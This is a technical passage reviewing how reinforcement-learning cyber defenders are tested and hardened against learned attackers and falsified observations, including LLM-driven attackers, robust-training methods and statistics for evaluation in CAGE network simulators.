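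When the attacker writes programs, the test needs another precaution because a program may try to read the simulator's hidden records. Masukawa and colleagues deducted 10 points for each attempt.

### Language models as attackers

Masukawa and colleagues built Trident, which replaces the red agent's neural network with language models. The planning model reads a summary of earlier games and makes a plan, and a program based on that plan plays a whole episode against the frozen defender. Trident then trains the planning model on the outcome. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender.

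Four of the defenders come from CAGE-4, where five blue agents cooperate to protect a segmented military network. The network's machines and services vary between episodes. The GNN defender uses a graph neural network, which treats the computer network as linked nodes. The two H-MARL defenders split the work into sub-tasks under a coordinating policy. In the MARL defender, each of the five agents learns only from its own part of the network. The fifth defender is a single PPO agent on a 15-machine CyberWheel network.

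The researchers also trained a conventional red agent with PPO against each defender, the same kind of test as Meijer's. The table gives blue's average return over three independent runs, each with 500 episodes in CAGE-4 and 188 in CyberWheel.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | Red trained with PPO | Trident | Loss under Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL 3 | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
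| H-MARL 4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| PPO (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

The 628% in the previous section is the average over the four CAGE-4 defenders. Masukawa and colleagues conclude that fixed, hand-written attackers are weak evaluators. They argue that a defender trained only against such an attacker learns to respond to that attacker's particular behavior, so testing against the same attacker cannot reveal the defender's blind spots. The table supports this, since every defender did far worse against Trident than against the script.

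The PPO results show why testing with only one kind of attacker can mislead. Against H-MARL 4, the PPO red agent did about a third of the damage that the script did, even though it had trained against that defender for 4 million steps. A tester whose only learned attacker was PPO might have concluded that H-MARL 4 copes well with adaptive opponents, but Trident drove it to the worst score in the table. In CyberWheel, PPO did slightly more damage than Trident. Since each attacker gives only a lower bound on the possible harm, the sensible estimate is the worst result from all of them, including scripts.

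Some of Trident's strength also came from its prompts and the rest of the system around the language model. When an untrained version of the same model proposed the strategies, the average loss was already 183%, although that figure excludes programs that crashed, which Trident's own figure includes. The researchers list the hand-written prompts and the reward design as limitations, because both need reworking for each new simulator. Trident therefore takes a lot of work to reproduce as a routine test, whereas a PPO attacker needs little more than the simulator.

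### Why percentages of negative returns mislead

Meijer reports that the trained attacker reduced blue's reward by more than 300%. Measured from Meander's score, the fall is

$$\frac{119.3 - 27.5}{27.5} \approx 334\%$$

The percentage change is 410% when measured from B-line's score and undefined when measured from the passive attacker's score of zero. The blue agent and its final score are the same in all three cases.

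The starting point of the scale is also arbitrary, so the percentage drop is a poor measure of security. Suppose CAGE-2 had given blue 1 point for every step, on top of the existing penalties. All episodes last 100 steps, so every score would rise by 100 and the best policy would stay the same. Meijer's figures would become 72.5 and −19.3, a drop of 127%.

The same problem distorts comparisons between defenders. H-MARL 4 has the smallest percentage loss of the four CAGE-4 defenders but the worst final score, because it already did badly against the script. The four percentage losses average 628%, but adding up the returns first (−1,447 under the script, −6,892 under Trident) gives a loss of 376%. Both calculations are correct, but I would trust neither figure without the returns beside it, and a table of returns makes both unnecessary.

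A difference in points is less misleading, especially when translated into events on the network. Blue lost 91.8 points more to the trained attacker than to Meander, which equals the penalty for about nine uses of Impact, or about eighteen uses of Restore if the evaluation kept the raised penalty of 5. Telling these very different failures apart requires a measure other than average return, such as the share of episodes in which the server went offline.

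### Sampling error and the meaning of zero

A share measured over 1,000 episodes is an estimate, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different one. For a share p measured over n independent episodes, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.594 and n = 1,000, the margin of error is 0.030, so blue's true success rate against this attacker probably lies between 56% and 62%. The 49.4% success rate in longer episodes is well below that range, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

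The formula is unreliable for rates near zero. B-line took the server offline in 3 of 1,000 episodes, for which the formula gives 0.3% ± 0.34%, a range that includes negative rates. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* uses for its win rates, avoids this because it is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Here it runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

Meander never took the server offline in 1,000 episodes, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 episodes would be (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives approximately the same limit. An attacker that succeeds in 0.3% of attempts has an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 episodes without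 a loss.

All of this applies only to the attacker in the test. The blue agent's clean record against Meander bounds what Meander can do to it, but not what Meijer's trained attacker can do.

### Results without an attack

A defender that restores every machine at every opportunity may be hard to attack but useless to the company that owns it. Testers therefore need to measure the defender's performance in quiet conditions as well as under attack, both before and after hardening. Gleave and colleagues found that a robot retrained only against its adversary no longer played well against the ordinary opponent. A second robot, retrained against both, lost 57% of its games against the ordinary opponent, up from 48%.

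Meijer's passive attacker tests for needless interference in CAGE-2. Against it, blue's return was 0.0 over 100,000 steps with green users active, so blue practically never used Restore without cause. However, the reward function does not penalize Remove, so a blue agent that kept killing legitimate users' programs could also score zero. The tester should count those actions separately.

### Variation between training runs

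Two reinforcement-learning agents with the same design, trained on the same simulator from different random starting points, can end up with quite different skills. The margins above and the narrow confidence intervals in the CAGE-2 results describe one trained blue agent against one trained red agent, however many episodes they play. They don't show how well the defender would perform if the company retrained it next month.

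*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of knowledge about deep reinforcement learning in security, checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for eleven common faults. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Two thirds did not properly examine variation between training runs, and 71% did not fully show that training had converged, that is, that the agent had stopped improving. More than half did not fully account for changing conditions, most often because they assumed that other actors, such as the attacker, never change. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous cyber defence, so these figures describe the wider field.

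To account for variation, McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They trained 20 PPO defenders on MiniCAGE under each of four settings. Changing a single setting altered the final scores drastically. After 2.5 million steps, scores had levelled off under two of the settings and were still improving under the other two. Convergence matters as much for red agents as for blue, because a test against a red agent that was still improving when training stopped underestimates the danger.

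They also trained defenders against one script or a mixture of the two, and tested each against all three.

| Blue trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture makes a defender less brittle, and their results partly support this. The mixture-trained agent does much better against B-line than the Meander-trained agent. But its lead over the B-line-trained agent in the last column is 1.2 points, well inside the confidence intervals. Training on both scripts improved the average score, but the mixture-trained agent's worst score is almost identical to the Meander-trained agent's.

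In another of their experiments, which is relevant to Meijer's last-moment rescues, a defender trained with blue moving first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when red moved first. Real attackers don't take turns with the defender, so the tester should run the final evaluation in both orders.

In a test with a learning attacker, both sides vary from run to run, and the two kinds of variation call for different treatment. Masukawa and colleagues trained one simplified version of the Trident attacker three times against the defender H-MARL 3, and blue's returns were −646, −1,358 and −741. The full version gave −843, −856 and −850. The researchers prefer the full version because it is reliable, and they attribute the simplified version's better average to one outlier. That is a fair way to choose a training method, but the outlier is the most important result for the owner of H-MARL 3, because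 it shows that an attack program exists that can reduce this defender's return to −1,358, and a real attacker would need to find it only once.

A reasonable plan for CAGE-2 would be to train five blue agents, and three red agents against each. For each blue agent, the tester keeps the most damaging attacker, trained or scripted, and then reports the spread of the five scores. The tester should choose the attacker on one set of episodes and compute the final score on another, because the worst of several noisy results tends to look worse than it really is. With Meijer's training lengths, this takes about 59 million simulator steps, so a fast simulator such as MiniCAGE would help.

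### Looking past the average return

Even a careful average measures only how well blue did by the reward function, which is a guess about what matters. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it. They recommend looking directly at the simulated network to see which machines red attacks, how often, and where blue uses its actions. The same report should include simple baselines. McFadden and colleagues suggest an agent that acts at random, because a good score may be partly due to the available actions. For example, a blue agent that places decoys at random would probably delay B-line quite well.

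*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) compares five defenders against the B-line attacker on an extended CAGE-2 simulator with three critical servers. The average number of successful attacks on those servers per episode was 964 for a defender that only monitors, 837 for one that follows a simple restoring rule, and 99 for a plain PPO agent. A PPO agent that had to respond at once to signs of compromise allowed 29, and one that also set up decoys in advance allowed 2.

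They then turned the counts into a score for each stretch of time Δt, so that an operator can see when the damage happened:

$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i \sum_j \Big( \sum_{t \in \Delta t} N_j(t) \Big)\, \mathrm{cost}(i, j)$$

N_j(t) is 1 if red disrupted server j at step t, and 0 otherwise. The index i runs over the owner's goals (confidentiality, availability and integrity), w_i is the weight of each goal, and cost(i, j) is the harm to goal i when server j goes down. Dividing by the largest possible value scales the drop in resilience to between 0 and 1.

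In the episode examined closely, the plain PPO agent suffered badly at first and then recovered, while the restoring rule lost a critical server and never got it back. The weight given to each server can change the scores. When the authentication server counted double, both defenders scored better because both had happened to protect it. Owners should therefore fix the weights before they see any results.

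An average over many attacks can hide a minority that do much more damage. Across 100 attacks on one network, the plain PPO agent's average drop peaked at about 0.2. Cadet and colleagues then grouped the attacks by how the damage developed and found that the drop reached about 0.4 in 16% of them. McFadden and colleagues recommend conditional value at risk, a standard measure that averages only the worst episodes, such as the worst 50 of 1,000.

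B-line reached that bad 16% by chance, since it does not adapt to blue and the episodes differed only in their random events. A red agent trained against the same defender would be rewarded for finding what those episodes have in common, and could learn to cause them on purpose.

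## Training against falsified observations

The threat model for the CAGE-2 network also lets red falsify the access readings of every machine it controls, whereas the trained attackers in the previous section did not tamper with blue's sensors. Blue therefore has to learn to act well when some of its readings may be false.

Researchers used video games and simulated robots to develop nearly all the methods for training against falsified observations. The observations in those settings are pixels, positions and speeds. Many of a network defender's observations are yes-or-no values, so the methods only partly apply.

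### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the standard formulation of the problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, an adversary ν shows the agent ν(s) instead, and the agent chooses its action from that. The action's effect and the reward still depend on the true state.

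The adversary must choose the reported state from the perturbation set B(s), which the designer defines for each true state s. For example, if red has root on User0 and User3, B(s) contains the true observation and every version of it with different access readings for those two machines. Without such a limit, the observations might carry no information, and no training would help.

For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of a state is the return that the agent can still expect if the adversary makes the most damaging choice now and at every later step:

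$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy, while the true state s determines what happens next. Applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess leads to the correct values, but doing this for every state is feasible only in small problems. The equation also assumes that the agent would see the full state if nobody interfered. This is not true of CAGE-2, so the equation is an approximation when applied to a network.

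An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state, but such a policy may not exist when an adversary falsifies the observations. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary can swap the readings so that the normally optimal policy earns nothing, while an agent that acts at random still earns something because it ignores the readings. They also proved that sometimes no policy, random or not, is best in every state, so the designer has to give up some protection in one state to gain it in another.

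Their most useful result limits what an attack can cost. It uses the total variation distance D between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the differences. Suppose blue restores User3 90% of the time on the true reading and monitors otherwise, but restores it only 5% of the time on a false one. D is then 0.85. For any policy,

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

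where V is the value without an attack and max |R| is the largest reward or penalty in one step. If a policy's choices barely change within the perturbation set, no attack on its readings can cost it much.

The bound is very loose, though. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest single-step reward, but in a game that has only penalties, like CAGE-2, the discounted loss can never exceed 100 times the largest penalty. The theorem therefore adds information only when D stays below about 0.005, and D is 0.85 in the User3 example. The theorem gives a good reason to train for small shifts, but no practical guarantee.

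### Penalising shifts in the policy

Training an agent on falsified observations, the obvious defence against them, can disrupt its learning. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. A humanoid robot that trained normally scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest one. When an attacker interfered with half of the training steps, the robot scored 234 without an attack and 98 under one, so it had hardly learned to walk. The training attack was fairly crude and aimed each false reading at the agent's own value estimates.

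They therefore left the training observations alone and added a penalty to the objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{return}\big] - \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

For each state the agent visits, the training program searches for the permitted false state that changes the agent's choices most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change. The weight κ sets how much this reduction counts relative to the return. For PPO, the program measures the change with a closely related distance that is easier to compute. For DQN, it penalizes the network whenever a false state could make another action score higher than the preferred one.

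The search inside the penalty can follow gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the readings has the most effect. It can also use convex relaxation, which calculates limits on the neural network's output, layer by layer, for the whole perturbation set. Neither method requires the agent to practice more in the environment, and relaxation increases computation by only a constant factor.

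The penalty worked well against the attacks of the time. The humanoid robot trained with it scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. The penalty improved its score even without an attack. In the video game Pong, a change of 1/255 in pixel brightness lowered a normal DQN agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

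A heavy penalty can make the agent insensitive to readings it needs. For a hopping robot, the largest κ reduced the score to 1,436 when there was no attack, compared with about 3,700 at a well-chosen setting. The basic penalty also treats all shifts alike. On the CAGE-2 network, the agent loses 0.1 points for restoring a workstation one step late, but can lose more than 10 for the same delay on the operational server.

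### Training on worst-case values

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates that second weakness with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are equally good without an attack, and a penalty can keep the agent's deviations small on either. Beside the bomb, however, a small deviation is enough to cause disaster. The paper's method, WocaR, teaches the agent to prefer the route away from the bomb.

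It rests on the set A_adv(s), which contains every action that some false state in B(s) would make the policy choose. The worst-case value of an action is then

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

Training adds three things to an ordinary algorithm:

1. For each recorded step, the program uses convex relaxation to work out which actions an adversary could cause at the next state. A second value network learns from the worst of them.
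2. The policy learns to choose actions with a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value.
3. A penalty on shifts counts more in states where the choice of action matters most.

Suppose red has just gained root on User3 in the CAGE-2 network. Blue would restore the machine on a true reading but only monitor on a false one, so A_adv contains both actions, and the worst-case value is calculated as if blue monitors. The expected loss lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to this state. A decoy on Enterprise0 stays useful whether or not the reading from User3 is true, so blue would learn to set one up early.

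WocaR needs no extra practice in the environment, because it calculates the adversary's effect instead of running one. In Liang and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking task, it earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best previous method, with about half the training steps and half the running time.

When training with convex relaxation fails, the agent is typically too cautious. The relaxation includes every action the adversary can cause but may also include others, so the agent may prepare for attacks that no one could carry out. In CAGE-2, such an agent might restore machines far too often.

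### Alternating with a learned adversary

In *alternating training*, the agent trains against an actual adversary. If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, for the same reason that fixing blue's policy made red's problem easier in the previous section. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the false state it presents to the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

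Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used PPO to train adversaries that falsify an agent's observations, without access to the agent's internals. A four-legged robot called Ant scored 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the strongest earlier attack, and −872 under the learned adversary, which made it move backwards.

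The ATLA training framework alternates between updating the adversary with the agent fixed and updating the agent with the adversary fixed.

In the second step, the agent needs memory. It faces a fixed adversary and sees only a distorted version of the state, so its problem is partially observable and past observations help. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the adversary could report a neighbouring square as the agent's position. They computed the best memoryless policy exactly, without a neural network, but the adversary still repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states reached a nearly perfect score under the same attack.

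On Ant, ATLA alone raised the score under the worst of hundreds of attackers from −872 to only 33. Adding a network with memory raised it to 716, and also adding the penalty on shifts raised it to 3,765. The penalty without ATLA gave 2,511. Memory without hardening gave −513, so memory helps little unless the agent learns to use it against an attacker.

The adversary must also be trained, which roughly doubles the number of training steps. Its task may be harder than the agent's. For example, in a game played from images, the adversary has to produce a whole false image at every step.

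*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reduces this burden with PA-AD, a method that splits the adversary in two. A "director" learns which way to push the agent's action probabilities, and an "actor" calculates a false observation that pushes them that way. In an Atari game, the director works with at most 18 action probabilities instead of thousands of pixels. The actor needs access to the agent's network, which is available during training. The saving would disappear in CAGE-2, because the director would have to work with 145 action probabilities, while an observation has only 52 bits.

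Another problem with alternating training, also seen in the Go and robot experiments, is that the agent may learn to beat only its training partner. Liang and colleagues observed that a walking robot trained against PA-AD had learned to hop on one leg, while their own agent lowered its body. They suspected that the hopping robot had overfitted to its attacker.

### Comparing the methods

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) introduced VALT, a method that needs no separately trained adversary, in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. They proved that, for a fixed agent, the adversary's value function is the agent's worst-case value function with the sign reversed, so one set of estimates can serve both. VALT is also *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from stored experience that earlier versions of the agent collected, whereas PPO discards such experience.

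VALT's adversary doesn't always choose the single worst reading. In one version, the probability of a false reading ŝ is

$$\nu(\hat s \mid s) \propto p(\hat s \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{V(s,\hat s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where p is a starting distribution, such as equal weight on every permitted reading, and V(s, ŝ) is the agent's value if it acts on ŝ while the truth is s. Suppose a true reading is worth −5 and the only alternative is worth −15. With α = 5, the adversary presents the false one 88% of the time, and with α = 50 it does so 55% of the time. This softer opponent makes learning more stable.

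Nakanishi and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robots. They built VALT on SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm. Each score is an agent's average over 20 episodes under the attack that hurt it most, and higher is better.

| Training method | Steps (millions) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no hardening | 5–10 | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
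| PPO with penalty | 5–10 | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| PPO with WocaR | 2–10 | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| PPO with ATLA | 10–20 | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PPO with ATLA and PA-AD | 10–20 | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| SAC, no hardening | 0.5–3 | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 0.5–3 | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| VALT, worst reading plus random ones | 0.5–3 | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
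| VALT, soft adversary | 0.5–3 | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

Most of the ATLA and VALT agents also used the penalty on shifts. VALT achieved the best scores on HalfCheetah and Hopper with a tenth or less of ATLA's training steps. The plain penalty did better on Walker with SAC and on Ant with PPO. No method was reliable on all four robots. WocaR, for example, had the best PPO score on Walker but scored below the unhardened agent on Ant. The scores are averages over episodes that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,428 for the first VALT version on Walker.

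Testing with only one kind of attacker would also be misleading for the Walker agent trained using PPO with the penalty. It scored 4,323 without an attack and about 4,000 against adversaries trained with PPO, but below 300 against adversaries trained with SAC.

The proportion of falsified readings matters too. When the soft version of VALT trained the Ant agent only on falsified readings, the agent became too pessimistic to learn. An even mix of true and false readings generally worked.

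### Certified robustness

All these scores measure performance only against tested attacks. A certificate is a proven lower bound on the agent's expected return under every attack of a given size, including untested ones.

One way to get a certificate is *policy smoothing*. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, in training and in use, and plays many episodes. If a share p of those noisy episodes reaches at least the return C, then under any attack of total size τ the share is still at least

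$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size τ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to readings over the whole episode. If 99% of noisy episodes reach C, at least 91% do so when τ equals σ, 63% when it equals 2σ and 25% when it equals 3σ. Combining such limits for many values of C gives a limit on the average return. In practice p is itself a cautious estimate from a finite number of episodes.

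More noise protects against larger attacks but lowers the agent's performance. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, tried to improve this trade-off for DQN agents. Their training method, CAMP, widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so that an attacker needs a larger change to swap their order. Widening the gap directly made the value estimates too high, so CAMP also trains an ordinary network and makes the main one imitate its choices.

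CAMP did better than training with noise alone on a pole-balancing task, a driving simulator and three Atari games, with agents certified using 10,000 episodes per setting. Its largest gain was on one version of the pole-balancing task, where it doubled the certified return. The gains on Atari were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long on most tasks, including the game Freeway, where it took 29.8 GPU hours instead of 14.6.

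### A voltage controller

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) adversarially trained an agent that controls the voltage on a simulated power grid with 123 connection points (buses) and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the agent adjusts inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries to keep every voltage within 5% of nominal. The attacker knows the agent's neural network and can falsify the voltage readings.

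Training used two attacks. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) changes all readings in a single step in the direction that most harms the agent. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes 20 smaller steps and stays within the same limits. Training ran for 9,000 episodes. Attacks started after the first 1,000 and then occurred with probability one half, because strong attacks at the beginning had made learning unstable.

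| Agent | Reward, no attack | Reward under FGSM | Reward under PGD | Voltage violations under FGSM | Voltage violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained against FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| Trained against PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

These totals cover 50 test episodes of 24 hours each. FGSM reduced the ordinary agent's reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused almost twice as many violations, so the average reward alone would have wrongly made FGSM look more dangerous. Training against FGSM, the weaker attack, left the agent vulnerable to PGD.

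The hardened agents also did slightly better without an attack. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks improved exploration. However, the ordinary agent committed 650 violations even without an attack, so it may have been a poor controller, and some of the gain may come from better training in general.

The voltage controller succeeded where the humanoid robot failed, although both were trained with gradient attacks. The late start and half-strength schedule probably helped, but the voltage test was also easier, because neither FGSM nor PGD optimizes over future steps and nobody trained a new adversary against the finished controller. Zero violations under these two attacks is therefore little evidence of how the controller would perform against the kind of adversary that made Ant walk backwards.

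Filtering observations at run time is an alternative to retraining. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) left a driving agent unchanged and cleaned its observations by averaging the outputs of three filters. In a motorway simulation, FGSM cut the agent's reward from 30.6 to 5.9, and the filters raised it to 18.4. The attack did not account for the filters, and an attacker who knew about them could target both the filters and the agent.

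### Yes-or-no readings

Voltages and joint angles can change by any small amount, but a compromise reading in the network simulator Yawning Titan can only be 0 or 1. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* uses this simulator, which gives the defender each node's compromise reading and vulnerability, along with a map of the network. A gradient describes the effect of raising a compromise reading from 0 to 0.01, but an attack that makes this change and then rounds to a legal value leaves the reading at 0.

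Convex relaxation lets each reading take any value between 0 and 1, so its limits cover many combinations of readings that no network could produce. These limits remain valid but may be too wide to be useful.

Policy smoothing fares worse because flipping one bit is a change of size 1. If 99% of noisy episodes reach C, guaranteeing that at least half still do after one flip in the whole episode requires noise with σ of about 0.43. An agent that rounds each noisy reading to the nearer of 0 and 1 then misreads about one bit in eight, or about six of CAGE-2's 52 bits at every step. If an attacker flips one bit at each of 100 steps, the total change has size 10, and the same guarantee requires σ of about 4.3. With that much noise, the agent misreads about 45% of the bits, so the readings are nearly worthless.

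The direct alternative is to list the false states and try them. Take a network of 100 nodes with 10 compromised, and let the attacker hide two compromises and invent two, the largest change that Han and colleagues allowed per step. The number of false states is

$$\binom{90}{2} \times \binom{10}{2} = 4{,}005 \times 45 = 180{,}225$$

If the attacker may also make fewer changes, the total is 229,376 states, including the true one. Checking 180,225 states at each of 5 million training steps would take about 900 billion evaluations of the agent's network.

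A greedy search needs much less computation, at 100 evaluations per step. It flips each of the 100 readings on its own, scores the damage, and combines the two most damaging hidden compromises with the two most damaging invented ones. This can miss flips that only cause damage together. Suppose blue isolates a server whenever either of two neighbouring nodes looks compromised, and both do. Hiding only one changes nothing, so each scores zero and the search misses the pair that would have worked. Separately scoring all pairs of hidden compromises and all pairs of invented ones would catch this case and take 4,050 evaluations.

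In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) used a greedy search of this kind on a cooking game. Their attacker changes the kitchen itself before the game starts, for example by leaving an onion on a counter, so the agent's readings are still accurate. They estimated the effect of each possible change separately and combined the most damaging ones.

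Wang and Liu also had to solve a problem that would matter in network training. An agent that an attack has completely disabled earns no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. They first used supervised learning to train the agent to act in the altered kitchen roughly as it had in the normal one, then switched to reinforcement learning. Chung and Zhang's late start serves a similar purpose.

### An untried experiment on the CAGE-2 network

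Apparently no published study has trained a network defender with any of these methods, though a short search of preprints is only weak evidence of this. The closest work is by Han and colleagues, who falsified a defender's readings during training and proposed a countermeasure against this form of poisoning.

An experiment on CAGE-2 looks feasible because the threat model keeps the perturbation set small. Red can rewrite the two access bits of each machine it holds, and all four values are legal readings. B(s) therefore has 4 members while red holds only User0, 16 once it also holds User3, and 1,024 when it holds five machines, as it does from step 14 if B-line meets no resistance. A small neural network can process 1,024 observations in a single batch, so the training program could find the worst reading and the set A_adv exactly at each step, without gradients or relaxation. VALT's formula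 for the soft adversary would also become a simple sum over the members of B(s).

The penalty on shifts looks the least promising of the methods here. When an attacker changes a few pixels in Pong, the ball stays where it was, so the right move stays the same. On the network, a false reading of "no access" for a compromised User3 is identical to the true reading for a healthy one. A strong penalty would push blue to act the same way whether User3 is compromised or healthy, so blue would either restore healthy workstations or leave red in place.

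Blue needs evidence that red cannot rewrite. In the example episode, network equipment reports the exploit on User3 at step 3, before red has root there. Two steps later, User3 reports no problem, and an agent that sees only the current readings may have lost the earlier clue. An agent with memory can notice that no clean-up followed the exploit and restore the machine.

Red can also use the same memory to mislead blue. A failed exploit against a healthy workstation takes red one step and could make blue distrust that workstation for the rest of the episode. A defender hardened against false readings would therefore still need to train against red agents that learn.

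## Training against red agents that learn

When red misleads blue through legal moves, every sensor reading is accurate, so filtering the readings doesn't help. Blue has to change its policy, and it can learn to do so only by training against opponents that behave this way. Designers can write more scripted red agents, train one red agent, train blue and red in turns, or maintain a growing pool of both, listed here from least to most demanding.

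### More scripts

Adding scripted attackers requires almost no extra training. The designer collects several, sets one aside, and draws one of the rest at random for each training episode. Training can stop when blue's score against the reserved attacker levels off. If that score falls while the training scores still rise, blue has begun to overfit to the attackers it trains against.

Experiments that varied only the attack script suggest that defenders commonly fit the script they train against. Kiely and colleagues found that CAGE-2 defenders changed strategy with the script they faced. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) tested several PPO defenders against a new script. The defenders did worse than they had against their training scripts, even though the new script was a less efficient attacker.

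Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, had a language model write different reward tables for an aggressive attacker and a stealthy one. The blue agent then trained with PPO on a 15-machine CyberWheel network. The red agent still followed a hand-written chain of steps from scanning to impact, so this is also evidence about scripted attackers rather than ones that learn.

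Another approach is to recognise the attacker at run time. Samaddar and colleagues trained models to predict red's latest action from blue's observations and tested them on B-line, Meander and a mid-episode switch between the two. A red agent that has learned its own tactics matches none of these models.

### One learned attacker

To retrain a defender against a learned attacker, the designer goes through three steps:

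1. Freeze blue and train a red agent against it.
2. Freeze that red agent and continue training blue, using the red agent in some episodes and scripts in the others.
3. Freeze blue again and train a new red agent against it from scratch.

The designer can stop if the new red agent does little more damage than the scripts. If it does about as much damage as the first red agent did, blue has only learned to beat that first agent. At Meijer's training lengths (about 2.6 million steps for red and 4 million for blue), training two red agents and fully retraining blue adds about 9 million steps.

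Outside network defense, defenders have usually done badly at step 3. New attackers beat both the retrained robots and the updated KataGo, which still lost 56% of games after training on the ring attack (see the section on testing).

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also tested two stronger defences: repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different neural-network architecture. Newly trained adversaries beat both. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring attack, so the defences did not protect even against the type of attack they had trained on.

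Retraining mainly changes what the defender does in situations that its training opponent creates, and a new attacker can steer the game into other situations. Defending should be easier in Go, which has three advantages that network defense lacks: fixed rules, a board that both sides can see in full, and a defender already stronger than any human.

### Taking turns

*Alternating training* repeats the retraining many times. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used it in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, where an adversary learned to push simulated robots off balance while the robots learned to move. The version for a network is:

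1. Train blue for a set number of steps while red stays frozen.
2. Train red for a set number of steps while blue stays frozen.
3. Repeat, with each side continuing from where its last turn ended.

The ATLA method in the previous section uses the same loop, except that its adversary falsifies readings. Pinto and colleagues' robots coped better with changes in mass and friction, but that is different from resisting a new adversary.

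To decide when to stop training, the designer can save a copy of blue every few rounds, train a new red agent from scratch against each copy, and stop once the damage these new agents do is no longer falling. This is a better guide than training scores, because blue's score tends to rise while blue trains and fall while red trains. At Meijer's training lengths, each check takes another 2.6 million steps.

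Alternating training can also cycle between policies. The table gives blue's average return for two blue policies against two red agents. Policy A is Meijer's blue agent. Its scores are rounded from the measurements, and −25 is the average over both scripts. Policy B is a hypothetical, more cautious defender.

| | Scripted red | Learned red |
|---|---|---|
| Blue policy A | −25 | −119 |
| Blue policy B | −60 | −40 |

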